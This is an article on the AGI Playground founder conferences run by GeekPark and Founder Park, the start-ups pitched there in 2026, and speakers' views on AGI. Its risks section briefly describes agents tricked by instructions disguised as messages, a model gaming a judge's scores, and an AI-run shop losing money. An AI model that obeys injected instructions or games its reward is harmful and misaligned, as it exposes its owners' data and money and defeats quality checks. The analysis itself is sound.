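# The AGI Playground conferences of GeekPark and Founder Park

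## The organizers, the four editions and their reception

AGI Playground is a yearly conference for people who start, build and finance AI companies. Founder Park, a community and media channel for AI founders, started it in Beijing in 2023 with the backing of its parent, the technology media and events company GeekPark (极客公园). The first three editions took place in Beijing and the fourth in Singapore, on 3 and 4 August 2026. The name refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. People in the industry define the term differently, and the organizers don't define it in their English description of the event, which is almost entirely about building companies.

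### GeekPark and Founder Park

Zhang Peng (张鹏) founded GeekPark. The chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing company that trains large AI models, has the same name, written with the same characters, so readers of reports on Chinese AI events can easily confuse the two men.

Founder Park was writing about AI within five months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On 24 April 2023, it published *互联网惊现 AI 鬼城，上万 AI 发帖聊天，人类禁止入内，这一天终于来了* (2023) on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. The article describes an online "ghost town" where thousands of AI accounts post and chat and humans may not join in. It was ordinary technology journalism for general readers, while the conference that began the same year had a narrower audience.

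Founder Park's other work for that audience shows most clearly why a media company would want to attract it. In the spring of 2025, Founder Park spent several weeks interviewing more than ten investment firms, including dollar funds, yuan funds and the investment arms of large technology companies. On 6 May it published the parts that the investors agreed to make public, as one long text with the separate interviews in a shared online folder. The portal NetEase (网易) later carried a repost, 网易's *中国 AI 投资人* (2026) ("China's AI investors"). In the introduction, Founder Park says it hopes the interviews will help close a "context gap" between investing and founding a company.

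They also describe a market with plenty of work for such a go-between. More founders were starting application start-ups, which build products mainly on models trained by others. Established dollar funds had become active again, and funds that used to back consumer goods or hardware were looking for AI projects. Two of the firms in the interviews, Alphaist and Creek Stone, were new, set up by investors who had left older firms. The investors credited much of the change to two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Manus. DeepSeek is a model company, meaning that it trains its own large general-purpose models. Manus sells an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction.

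Founder Park also offers founders more direct help. In an article about the 2026 conference, its staff invite AI teams to get in touch and promise to help them find early users, feedback and contacts through press coverage, the Founder Park community and an "AI product market". A conference provides much of the same help in one place over two days. It also gives a media company interviews and a reason for founders and investors to stay in touch with it. The last benefit is an inference, but it fits how Founder Park used the Singapore edition, which it turned into a long article about start-ups that opens with a call for more of them.

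AGI Playground is easy to confuse with two other events. GeekPark's yearly Innovation Festival covers technology and consumer products in general. Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the other event, AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists its keynote speakers as leading researchers and founders from Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent.

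### Beijing, 2023 to 2025

The organizers describe the earlier editions in one sentence of *AGI Playground 2026 @Singapore*, their event listing on the tourism site Visit Singapore. They write that the conference ran in Beijing for three consecutive years from 2023 and drew "1,500+ AI-native builders each time", but give no dates, venues, themes or speakers.

The attendance figure deserves some caution because it comes from the organizers and no outside count is available. They give the same round number for three different years, in a text promoting a fourth event. They do not explain who counts as an "AI-native builder", or whether the figure includes investors, journalists and staff. A four-figure crowd is plausible for a Beijing technology conference in those years. If the figure is right, the three editions together recorded at least 4,500 attendances, though some people presumably came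 more than once.

### Singapore, August 2026

For the fourth edition, the organizers chose Gardens by the Bay, a park and events site on Singapore's waterfront, and planned for 400 to 500 seats, at most a third of the attendance they claim for each Beijing edition. The seat figure is planned capacity, not a count of attendees. The organizers presented the small size as a selling point. They write that people come to AGI Playground "to build", not to network for its own sake, and they promised "No filler sessions" and "No pay-to-play stages", meaning that nobody can buy a speaking slot.

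Who spoke is harder to establish than the publicity suggests. The organizers advertised a "speaker and guest network" spanning ten named companies "and more":

- OpenAI, Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA
- HeyGen, ElevenLabs and Cursor, which make AI tools for video, voice and programming
- the Chinese model companies Moonshot AI and MiniMax
- the Chinese hardware makers Unitree (robots) and Insta360 (cameras)

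A network of speakers and guests can include people who sat in the audience or came to an earlier edition, so the list does not show that anyone from these companies spoke in Singapore.

The agenda, which Founder Park published on 27 July, a week before the opening, is a better guide. Its headline lists the main attractions, *全议程来了！景鲲、刘靖康、OpenAI、AMI Labs，还有50+投资机构，都在这里！* (2026). Jing Kun (景鲲) is a co-founder of Genspark, which makes an AI agent for office work, and Liu Jingkang (刘靖康) is the founder of Insta360. AMI Labs is the research company started by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. The headline does not name the representatives of OpenAI or AMI Labs. Of the ten companies in the tourism listing, it includes only OpenAI, by name, and Insta360, through its founder.

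The "50+" in the headline refers to investment firms. If each had sent just one person, investors would have filled at least a tenth of the seats, so it is fair to describe the event as a meeting of founders and funders, regardless of the organizers' views on networking.

The agenda was issued a week ahead, so it shows only who was expected. Founder Park's own article of 24 August, which NetEase reposted as 网易's *今年 AGI 大会上，这 10 个创业团队最受关注* (2026) ("The ten start-up teams that drew the most attention at this year's AGI conference"), covers people who did appear. They took part in the Founder Show, a session in which ten start-ups had 15 minutes each to present and then answer judges' questions. The presenters included William Yang, chief executive of the video company SigmaZ, and Pascal Hu, chief technology officer of EigenFlux, which is building a communications network for agents. Hu had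 earlier worked on training large models at MiniMax. The advance publicity's list of famous names did not include either company. The presentations alone would have taken two and a half hours, a substantial share of a two-day programme for companies that few people in the audience probably knew.

### The move abroad

The organizers call the Singapore edition the conference's "global debut" and give no other explanation for leaving Beijing. The phrase suggests that they wanted an international audience, as does an English listing that names ten companies, six of them based outside China.

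Chinese founders' business reasons for looking abroad are better documented. In Founder Park's 2025 interviews, Ren Bobing of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures (创新工场) said that Manus had won worldwide recognition soon after its launch, which he thought very hard for a Chinese company, and had shown that a Chinese company could raise money in the United States. The interviewers noted that American investors had quietly begun to watch Chinese teams. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu, an AI researcher at Tencent, said in ChinaTalk's translation that American businesses are more willing to pay for software and that building such products purely within China is very difficult, "so many teams choose to go overseas".

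The organizers may have tried Singapore because founders were looking for customers and investment abroad, but none of these speakers was discussing AGI Playground. The organizers may have had other motives, such as cost or the difficulty of bringing American guests to Beijing.

### Reception

Almost everything published about the Singapore edition comes from its organizers. This is easy to miss because Founder Park's articles also appear on Sina and NetEase, two of China's largest news portals. Both portals credit the texts to GeekPark, and Sina adds a notice that they represent only their author's views. The reposts date from late September 2026. Sina published its copy of the agenda eight weeks after the conference, with the line that there were seven days to go still in the text.

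The August article is headlined as a list of the ten teams that drew the most attention, but its introduction identifies them only as the ten that presented at the Founder Show and gives no measure of attention, such as votes or judges' scores. The founders supplied the product descriptions, including the figures for speed and number of users, and Founder Park repeated them without an outside check. The article is useful as a detailed record of what founders chose to tell a room of investors.

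There is no known independent press report, participant's account or published criticism of the Singapore edition, though some may exist, particularly on Chinese social media, where much of the discussion of such events takes place. After the AGI-Next summit, by contrast, the Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心) released a transcript of some 40 pages, and ChinaTalk translated about half of it into English with explanatory notes. Readers who were not there can therefore check what a speaker said against the surrounding discussion. For AGI Playground 2026, they mostly have to rely on what the organizers chose to publish.

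## What start-ups can build as AI models improve

An application start-up depends on suppliers that can become its competitors. When a model company improves its model, the start-up's product usually improves too, but so do rival products, and the model company may start offering the same service itself. Founder Park built the 2026 Founder Show around this worry. It begins its article on the session, which 网易 reposted, by asking what start-ups can still do as large models take over more and more.

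Twenty months earlier, people in the same circle had almost the opposite complaint, that the models were too expensive and too hard to control to build on. The discussion changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but the best records of it before the Founder Show are livestreams and interviews from outside the conference.

### From expensive models to cheap ones

In an early, undated presentation on what its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, called "AI 2.0", the investment firm Sinovation Ventures warned that rising computing costs would give rich technology giants a monopoly advantage and make it hard for start-ups and universities to produce competitive models. The firm planned to invest in applications and platforms, as well as companies that make chips or cut the cost of training models.

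Many Chinese companies trained models anyway. TechNode (2024) reported that China's internet regulator had registered 117 large models by 28 March 2024. Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, told TechNode that the industry disagreed about the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Some people thought that returns were already diminishing, while others saw rapid progress. Wu thought that the law still mattered. The disagreement was also important for application founders, because a product that makes up for models' weaknesses keeps its value if models stop improving but may lose it if the next release fixes those weaknesses.

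Wang Hua (汪华), Sinovation's managing partner, gave a talk on trends in AI applications at AGI Playground 2024. Founder Park later wrote that the audience loved it, but did not repeat the argument. The remark comes from its introduction to a livestream on 26 December 2024, in which Zhang Peng of GeekPark interviewed Wang and two founders. The edited conversation is available as 网易's *张鹏对谈汪华、袁进辉、胡修涵* (2026), another repost. It shows what Wang thought at the end of 2024, but it is not a record of the conference talk.

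His main complaint was cost. OpenAI said it had cut the price of its voice model by 60%, but by Wang's account a few minutes of use still cost tens of dollars. Consumer products needed prices at least 10 to 20 times lower. He thought the voice and video technology was already good enough, so a large enough fall in price might set off a boom. Control was also a problem, because developers of specialized products could rewrite their instructions to a model every day and still not get what they wanted. Wang had some hope for a new OpenAI method of fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. If OpenAI's description was accurate, a few dozen to about a hundred examples would be enough to greatly improve a model's performance on a specialized task.

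The other guests were Yuan Jinhui (袁进辉), whose company SiliconFlow sells developers access to models, and Hu Xiuhan (胡修涵), the founder of the AI content community Nieta (捏Ta). The new models' ability to reason impressed Yuan most, and he expected it to make agents and "digital workers" practical. Hu had noticed that many more people had tried AI, and he liked the idea that people in remote areas could reach ChatGPT by telephone. Wang advised founders to stay alive by any means in 2025 because, he said, an opportunity this large comes at most twice in a lifetime.

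The mood had improved by the time Founder Park published its investor interviews, which also took place outside the conference, on 6 May 2025. The first of the unattributed remarks at the top is that models are not a game for venture capital and that DeepSeek has already taught everyone how to make them. Founder Park wrote in the introduction that Manus had proved that applications were Chinese companies' home ground, after two years in which people had been a little unsure of this.

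The investors credited Manus's success more to product decisions than to technical invention. Zheng Can of Linear Capital (线性资本) said Manus had combined abilities that existing models already had, especially reasoning, into a product that could handle many kinds of long task. He thought it had probably taken half a year or less to build, without a very large staff. The hard part was choosing what to build while the technology kept changing, and the team had been willing to drop its earlier ideas until it found one that worked. Ren Bobing of Sinovation recalled that the team had gone part of 2024 without finding a second source of growth.

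ZhenFund (真格基金) had backed Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, four times, starting with his previous project. Liu Yuan (刘元) of ZhenFund said that an investor who went looking for agent companies could never have invested in Manus. On this view, the lasting asset is a founder who can change products when the models change, and any single product may be temporary.

This is a serious answer to the problem that improving models pose for start-ups, but Manus is weak evidence for it. Founder Park asked about the company because it had just succeeded. An investor who backs the same person four times and loses everything is much less likely to be interviewed, so the interviews cannot show how often the approach works.

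Other investors in the selection looked for customers and products that start-ups would not easily lose to a better model. One argued that Chinese customers pay for results rather than for tools that make them more efficient, so a specialized agent should not be judged like the business software that Chinese investors had lost money on. Another pointed to Plaud, which sells an AI voice recorder and had passed $70 million in yearly revenue. After almost two years, the investor could not name a second competitor.

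### Tap8 and the speed of reading

The ten teams at the Founder Show in August 2026 came from agent infrastructure, agents, hardware, AI-native content and "physical AI", meaning AI that works in robots and other machines. Founder Park described them as trying to work out what becomes scarce once models are cheap and capable enough, whereas the starting point had previously been high prices and weak models. SigmaZ and EigenFlux, the first two companies in Founder Park's account, gave very different answers.

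SigmaZ's product, Tap8, generates interactive video while the user waits. William Yang, the chief executive, was 23 and had left Cambridge ten months earlier to work on his third start-up. His co-founder, Derek, had been a technical lead at Amazon's AGI Lab. Yang argued that human attention is now the scarce resource. By his figures, leading models write about 300 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) a second, while people read about 5. He concluded that AI should show people things instead of writing to them.

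The reading figure of five tokens a second, roughly 225 English words a minute, is reasonable. But the ratio only shows that models write faster than people read. Yang's argument also depends on people taking in information faster from interactive video than from text, and he gave no measurement of that. A model can also narrow the gap by writing a shorter answer, and much of what models write, such as code, needs no human reader. A buyer probably learns more from a 3D model of headphones, one of Yang's examples, than from several paragraphs, but it is less clear that video would help someone check a contract.

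Most AI video models generate pixels directly, which works well for a fight between Superman and Captain America (Yang's example) but badly for exact numbers and labels. Tap8 writes code for the text, charts, forms and mathematics, and generates pixels only for the parts that should look realistic. Yang called the code the skeleton and the pixels the skin. Since part of the result is a working program, users can click on objects, drag them, rotate them and ask further questions. In another example, Tap8 produces a business briefing on SpaceX with revenue data and launch sites that the viewer can explore.

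SigmaZ gets its speed from a diffusion language model, which drafts many tokens together and improves the draft over several passes. Ordinary, autoregressive language models write one token after another. Yang said SigmaZ's model writes more than 1,000 tokens a second and users wait at most about five seconds. The two figures are consistent, since five seconds at that speed would allow for about 5,000 tokens, enough code for a modest interactive page.

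Yang said the model was about ten times as fast as mainstream autoregressive models on consumer graphics chips, but it is only a little more than three times as fast as the 300 tokens a second he gave for leading models. He also said it cost about 1% as much as the best pixel-based video models. In 2024 Wang Hua had hoped for this kind of fall in price, but part of the saving may come from generating fewer pixels. Yang did not say how many people use Tap8 or pay for it.

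### EigenFlux and a network for agents

Pascal Hu of EigenFlux thinks that agents are already intelligent enough but lack a way to find each other. He argued that the internet was built for people, with pages full of layout, buttons and navigation, while an agent needs only the content and some data describing it. Hu said that an agent uses over 90% fewer tokens reading a site's RSS feed, a plain list of updates that software can read, than reading the full pages.

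He also said that people receive a lot of information without searching for it, through news, social media and short videos, but most agents have to search on a fixed schedule. Searching too often wastes tokens, and waiting too long may leave them with outdated information.

EigenFlux tries to solve this with broadcasts and private messages. With permission, an agent describes in ordinary language what its user cares about or needs. The network passes the message to agents for which it may be relevant, and any of them can continue the conversation in private. For example, an investor's agent could announce which fields the investor wants to fund. The agent of a founder who is raising money could reply, and the two agents would exchange background information and free times for a meeting. Hu expects these exchanges to develop into an economy in which agents offer services, build trust and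 trade.

He reported that more than 1,000 agents joined within 24 hours of the launch and that over 4,500 were now connected. About 20% of the broadcasts that matched supply with demand led to a useful contact. In the company's own experiments, agents were five times better at taking useful initiative than agents that only searched on a schedule.

The number of connected agents shows that developers were curious enough to try the network, but not how many people are behind the agents, since one developer can connect dozens, or how many agents stayed active after joining. The 20% figure would be impressive for a busy network, but Hu did not give the number of broadcasts when he reported it or explain who decides whether a contact was useful. "Useful initiative" could also mean many things. The saving from RSS is easier to believe, but RSS is an old, open format, so an agent can get the same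 saving without joining EigenFlux.

### Whether a better model erases a product's advantage

Events after the conference gave founders more reason to worry. 宇琪 reported in *Meta、OpenAI、Google集体杀入，个人Agent一夜爆红* (2026) that personal assistants had suddenly become the most popular type of AI product. Elon Musk's company xAI had launched Grokbot in August, and Meta had followed with Muse in September. Hu had a similar assistant in mind for EigenFlux, one that knows its user's interests and acts on them. These launches could bring many more agents to the network, or the large companies could connect their own agents to each other and leave EigenFlux out.

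Chinese start-ups were under similar pressure at home. The journalist Li Na (李娜) wrote in *流沙之上* (2026) that independent AI application companies might have less room to survive than at any time in the previous two years. Large companies had begun to release general office agents, and investors were losing enthusiasm for applications. One of the three founders in the article is Jing Kun of Genspark, whose office agent now competes directly with those of much larger firms.

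However, large companies have not driven out all the start-ups. In October 2026, Yoky and Sun Rui of the technology outlet 硅星人 reported that Manus and another leading application company, LibTV, had both raised large sums. So ZhenFund's bet on Xiao Hong still looked good more than a year after the interviews, at least to other investors. But Yoky and Sun also found that many people who build applications no longer knew what to build next, so the market may be bad for start-ups other than the few leaders.

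There were also more competitors, because if one founder could build a product in a week, others probably could too. AGI-Signal (2026), published on the technology site TMTPost, described a boom in AI applications now that AI had made it easier to start a company. Some of the new founders had left large technology firms, and others were developing products inside them, where teams compete with each other.

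The strongest argument for start-ups is that customers need more than a product that works once. Muji (2026) made this argument in *创业第一年* after a year as co-founder of a start-up with an AI design product called Seede. Muji, who studied philosophy and came from marketing, wrote about 400,000 lines of code with the AI programming tool Cursor and came to think that the first working version is a founder's greatest illusion. AI had made the code easy to write, but somebody still had to maintain it, control who could change it and check its quality.

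Muji's company learned this when it wanted to attract visitors from search engines. It first had AI write the web pages, then built its own system for managing them, and finally adopted an established one. Muji concluded that start-ups should keep their distance from what models do. Model companies can't look after a customer's business for years, so start-ups should do that work, at first by sending engineers to the customer. This is one founder's experience, and Muji has an interest in the conclusion, but it fits the other evidence. The large companies moved first into general assistants and office agents, which they can sell to everyone in the same form.

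GeekPark gave founders similar advice in the headline of an article that 网易 reposted in September 2026, telling them to stop competing over models and get the job done. Founder Park also warned makers of AI hardware not to force a product to be "AI-native" just for the label. Neither piece has a confirmed connection to the conference.

### Whether user data protects a start-up

Yang thought data would protect SigmaZ. In a year, the company had collected more than 100,000 videos with human feedback and worked with 1,000 experts from 50 fields to develop its quality standards. When Tap8 produces a faulty result, SigmaZ can trace the fault to a particular piece of code. A second AI system uses such feedback to improve the model, which Yang said gets better every week. He argued that by the time a rival had copied the method, SigmaZ's system would have improved exponentially.

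This could work if the data keeps producing improvements that competitors can't get elsewhere. Yang gave no measurements of improvement over time, so it is unclear whether progress is exponential or already slowing down. He also said that tastes in visual design keep changing and that the standards must change with them. That makes old feedback less valuable and favours whoever has the most users now, which could easily be a large company that enters the market late.

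Wang Hua's 2024 remarks on fine-tuning point to another difficulty. If about a hundred good examples can greatly improve a model at a specialized task, a rival may not need 100,000. A small company can still benefit from having the expertise to choose the right hundred, but a competitor can hire experts too.

EigenFlux relies on its network more than on stored data. Each new agent makes the network more useful to the others, and a latecomer would have to attract agents to an empty network. This is an advantage when leaving is hard, but leaving may be very easy for software agents, because an agent can listen to two networks at once for little more than the cost of the extra tokens.

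The investors in 2025 seemed to have less faith in this kind of protection. One remark that Founder Park selected describes a poster in Manus's office. It quotes a Silicon Valley investor who admired the company for having "No secrets, just sheer execution speed".

### Whether start-ups should train models

The investor who said that models were not a game for venture capital was talking about companies that train large general models from scratch. One reason is that the company that goes first pays the most and may not stay ahead for long. Wang had already said in the livestream that once OpenAI had shown that a method worked, Chinese companies could catch up quickly, and later versions would need far less computing power. He gave the example of a system that generates 1,024 attempts at an answer today and might do as well with 8 in future.

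The later results of Chinese model companies partly support this view. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that text models and general assistants earned little revenue in China and that model companies were growing mainly through customers abroad. DeepSeek had become partly state-owned and had no conventional business model. Its valuation rested on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support, which a private fund would find hard to repeat.

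Zhipu, however, shows that backing a model company could pay off for early investors. It had gone public by January 2026, according to ChinaTalk, which gave those investors a way to sell their shares. But they had invested before DeepSeek's success changed the market, so Zhipu's listing is compatible with the view that it was too late to start another model company in 2025.

SigmaZ instead did further training on a diffusion language model for one purpose, and says that this gave it the speed its product needs. A start-up can afford this kind of training much more easily, and Wang had similar hopes for fine-tuning in 2024. The risk is that a general model becomes fast enough to do the same job, which would leave SigmaZ to rely on its design and its users, like any other application start-up.

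## What speakers said about the arrival and risks of AGI

No speaker at any of the four editions is known to have defined AGI or given a date for its arrival. The timing matters to start-ups because how long they can keep an advantage depends partly on how fast general models improve.

This may reflect the surviving record more than the conference itself. Founder Park praised Wang Hua's 2024 talk without repeating its argument, and other talks from the Beijing years are at least as hard to trace. The best account of what people said on stage covers the Founder Show of August 2026, where founders gave short pitches to investors and few would have used the time to present a theory of AGI.

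GeekPark's founder, Zhang Peng, has taken an interest in the subject outside AGI Playground. Soon after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, he joined the founders of Moonshot AI and other companies for a discussion at Alibaba's Apsara Conference. Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* introduces the discussion by noting that some people thought o1 was the biggest advance since GPT-4, while others thought the progress was exaggerated.

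Two years later, the Founder Show started from the assumption that models would keep getting better. This is general confidence rather than a forecast, since people could agree with it whether they expect AGI in two years or in twenty.

Some of the publicity used "AGI" as little more than a name for the AI business. The Singapore audio company Vocalbeats.AI announced its partnership in *Vocalbeats.AI Named Strategic Partner Of AGI Playground 2026* (2026), a statement carried by Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama. It linked the partnership to voice AI, product design centred on people and Singapore's AI industry, all of which would matter just as much if AGI never came.

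### SigmaZ and self-improvement

William Yang of SigmaZ came close to the usual debate about AGI when he called his company's training method "visual recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement normally means that an AI system helps build a better one, which is then better at building the next. Some researchers think this loop could lead quickly from human-level AI to something far more capable, and worry that people could not supervise it.

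SigmaZ's loop is much narrower. In Founder Park's account, which 网易 reposted, Yang said a model that can interpret images gives feedback on Tap8's results, and an AI programming agent uses that feedback for long-term improvements. SigmaZ trains its model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

Yang did not say that the programming agent or the model giving the feedback also improves at its own task. If neither does, "recursive" overstates what is a partly automated way of improving a product. His report of weekly progress is therefore weak evidence about how soon AGI will come.

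The method raises a familiar safety problem on a small scale. A model rewarded according to a judge's scores may learn to produce what scores well instead of what users need. An attractive chart with a wrong number could score well if the judge mainly evaluates the design. SigmaZ's human feedback and outside experts should catch some of these mistakes, but Yang gave no error rate.

### EigenFlux and agents that are "intelligent enough"

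Pascal Hu said that agents lack connections rather than intelligence. He described people and agents as two completely different species that one system cannot serve. He also divided the growth of an "autonomous agent economy" into three stages. In the first, which he said had already begun, agents share information they have picked up from the real world. The second is matching supply with demand.

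This suggests a route to more capable AI that does not depend on a better model, though it does not define AGI. Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, give the idea some support. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how AI handles unfamiliar environments, the model scored about 62% in one set-up and 98% in another that managed its memory differently. The 虎嗅网 commentary *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) ("AGI will not in fact arrive the way we imagine") reports these scores and argues that AGI will develop out of whole systems made up of a model and its memory, tools and permissions.

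However, better memory helped one agent do its own task. That doesn't mean the agent would also have done better by exchanging messages with thousands of strangers' agents.

Reliability is a bigger difficulty for Hu's claim. In 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), the commentator Hu Zhe (胡喆) reported that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Newer models may well do better, but the size of the drop shows how much depends on the reliability a task requires. An agent that is right four times out of five is useful for telling its owner about a promising project, but not reliable enough to agree the terms of an investment.

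### Announcements that AGI has arrived

Within five weeks of the Singapore edition, executives at two companies in its advertised network announced that AGI was here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" on 3 September. Three days later, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post where he also gave the number of NVIDIA systems used to train Astra and said that 400,000 more chips were on the way. Neither man is known to have spoken at AGI Playground, but their announcements show how hard it would be to check a forecast made there.

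When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept connected with OpenAI's mission. Under the agreement's terms until April 2026, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft if it declared AGI and an independent panel of experts confirmed it. The companies then replaced this condition with fixed dates, so they no longer need to agree on when AGI arrives.

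OpenAI's own definition is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hu Zhe contrasts this with three other approaches:

- The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns.
- Google DeepMind compares its profile of mental abilities with that of people.
- Anthropic looks at how much it speeds up research.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Astra could work for days on projects that combined several kinds of job, and it produced mathematical proofs that a computer could check. Those results matter most to someone who defines AGI by useful work. In unfamiliar environments, Astra invented its own notation and worked more efficiently than the median person, but it didn't carry the notation over to the next task, which is a serious weakness for someone who defines AGI by learning.

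Hu Zhe concluded that AGI had not arrived, partly because people would stop arguing about it if it had. That argument is weak because people who use incompatible definitions can keep disagreeing however capable the models become. The fall in reliability is a better reason for caution, at least for anyone who expects AGI to handle most intellectual work.

Elon Musk's forecast from the same week is easier to test. He said that by the end of 2027, AI should be able to do all digital work independently, meaning every task that does not require physically changing the world. The forecast has a deadline and a demanding standard, but it does not specify how well the AI must do the work. As of December 2026, it is too early to judge it.

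### Risks in the founders' presentations

No edition has a confirmed session on loss of control, misuse, job losses, unreliable products, regulation or competition with the United States. The headline of Founder Park's published 2026 agenda advertises speakers and investors instead of subjects, so it is a poor guide to what the two-day programme covered. Founder Park wrote its article on the Founder Show to present products and the founders' main ideas, so if a judge asked about safety, the article could easily have omitted the exchange.

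Yang discussed reliability as a reason to buy his product. Tap8's code can display a number exactly, but it can't correct a wrong one. The SpaceX briefing also gives viewers a way to invest, so a mistake in it could cost them money, and the polished presentation might make the mistake harder to notice.

The need for permission in Hu's network gives users some protection, but an agent that accepts messages from strangers may also receive instructions disguised as information, such as a fake funding offer written to make it reveal its owner's plans. The risk grows if agents can trade, because a successful trick could then lose the owner money as well as expose private information. Agents would need some protection from the start, before the trust that Hu expects has developed.

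Hu Zhe describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved time off without proper judgement and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The owners had to bear the loss. Working out who should pay could be much harder in an economy of agents, where a bad deal might involve two owners, two model companies and the network.

The other 虎嗅网 commentary argues that regulators should examine whole systems, because a model's abilities depend so much on what surrounds it. On a network like EigenFlux, testing each model separately would miss any harm caused by interactions between agents. The commentary also warns that as companies reorganize their work around AI and their staff lose the old skills, they could become dependent on AI before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. If founders and investors came to rely on agents to find each other, they could face a mild version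 of this dependence.

The published account of Yang's talk doesn't mention jobs, although one of his examples, a live workout in which the user can change the coach at any time, covers part of a personal trainer's work. The wider evidence on employment is mixed. Hu Zhe cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. He also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Young workers could therefore lose out even while the companies that use AI are growing.

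In the surrounding interviews, competition with the United States comes up mainly as a business matter. Wang Hua's remark about catching up with OpenAI, which he made in the 2024 livestream and not at the conference, was about cost and speed. There is no known discussion at AGI Playground of whether such competition would leave companies less time to make their models safe.
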